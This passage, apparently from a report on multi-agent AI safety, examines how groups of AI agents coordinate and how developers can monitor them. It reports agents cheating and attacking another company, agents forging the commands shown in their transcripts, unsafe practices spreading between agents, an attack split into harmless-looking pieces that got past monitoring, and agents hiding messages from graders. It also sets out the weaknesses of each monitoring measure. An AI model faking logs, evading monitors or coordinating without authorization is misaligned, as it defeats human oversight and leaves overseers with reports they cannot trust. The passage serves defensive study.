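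This last point is weaker than it looks, because an agent that waits for instructions can still take them from another agent. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another, and they used older models than the July tests did.

The sceptic is largely right about the form and timing of coordination, though, and human organizations are probably the better comparison. The games are useful mainly because researchers can rerun them. Baker and colleagues could remove the walls, separate the networks or reduce the number of players, and see which tactics disappeared. Nobody can rerun the events of July 2026 with one of their causes removed, and METR's investigators couldn't even run the internal model again. The games also show what happens when training rewards a result without checking how agents achieved it, and OpenAI found the same problem in its own training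 records.

### How can developers watch a whole group?

Monitoring each agent separately can fail when no single agent does anything alarming. Anderson describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and then gave them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring initially failed to detect that the pieces were parts of an attack.

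The Hugging Face case was easier in this respect, because individual agents wrote that they were cheating or attacking another company. A monitor reading one agent's reasoning could have raised the alarm, but it would have been less able to show that hundreds of agents were working together, or which to stop first.

Developers rarely test for group behaviour before they release a model. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of such testing in the system cards that companies publish with their models: Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated vending-machine business, and a set of basic group tests for Claude Opus 5. A test with a few agents is affordable, but it can easily miss behaviour that appears only among thousands.

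Testing a larger group takes more computation, and the results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws together and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the same software alone. The group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (pieces of words), and the separate agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million. The group's rate was about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the separate agents. But the group found about half of its flaws in places the separate agents had not been assigned to search. Where both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so testing the agents separately would still have been a poor way to predict what the group could find.

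Reid and colleagues, along with OpenAI and Anderson, describe several ways to monitor or limit groups in use:

| Measure | How it works | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint records | Every running copy has its own identity, and the log shows what it did and what it passed on | Someone has to analyse the records, and harm may have no single cause to find |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | An AI monitor looks for signs of cheating, break-ins or deception and alerts staff | Needs staff day and night, and fails if agents don't write down their plans |
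| Traps | A system raises the alarm when an agent touches something it has no reason to use | Catches only agents that find the trap |
| Checks of the final result | A separate check compares the group's result with the original task | Can miss harm that agents cause along the way |
| Mixed models | Agents and monitors run on different models | More work to maintain, and different models can still make the same mistake |
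| Isolation | Agents can't write anything that other agents can read | Also prevents useful cooperation, and one overlooked connection can be enough |

Most of the other measures depend on joint records, which are expensive to read. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days to examine a single incident. Reid and colleagues also point out that some failures arise from many individually reasonable actions. A complete record can show how such a failure happened without identifying an agent to blame.

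OpenAI has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also drawing up rules for which events require a response, including unauthorized coordination between agents. False alarms could therefore become disruptive, since each one that staff can't quickly rule out stops an experiment.

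Monitors also need records that agents can't alter. During the July tests, agents developed a way to show one command in their transcript while running another. METR found faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these appeared to be small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and scorers use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are different from the records METR received.

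OpenAI also plans to penalize more kinds of misbehaviour during training. Anderson warns that adding another AI grader won't be enough if misbehaviour still leads to high rewards, because models may learn to misbehave more subtly. Agents that post their plans on a message board are fairly easy to catch, but agents that have learned to avoid a grader might hide their messages in ordinary-looking work.
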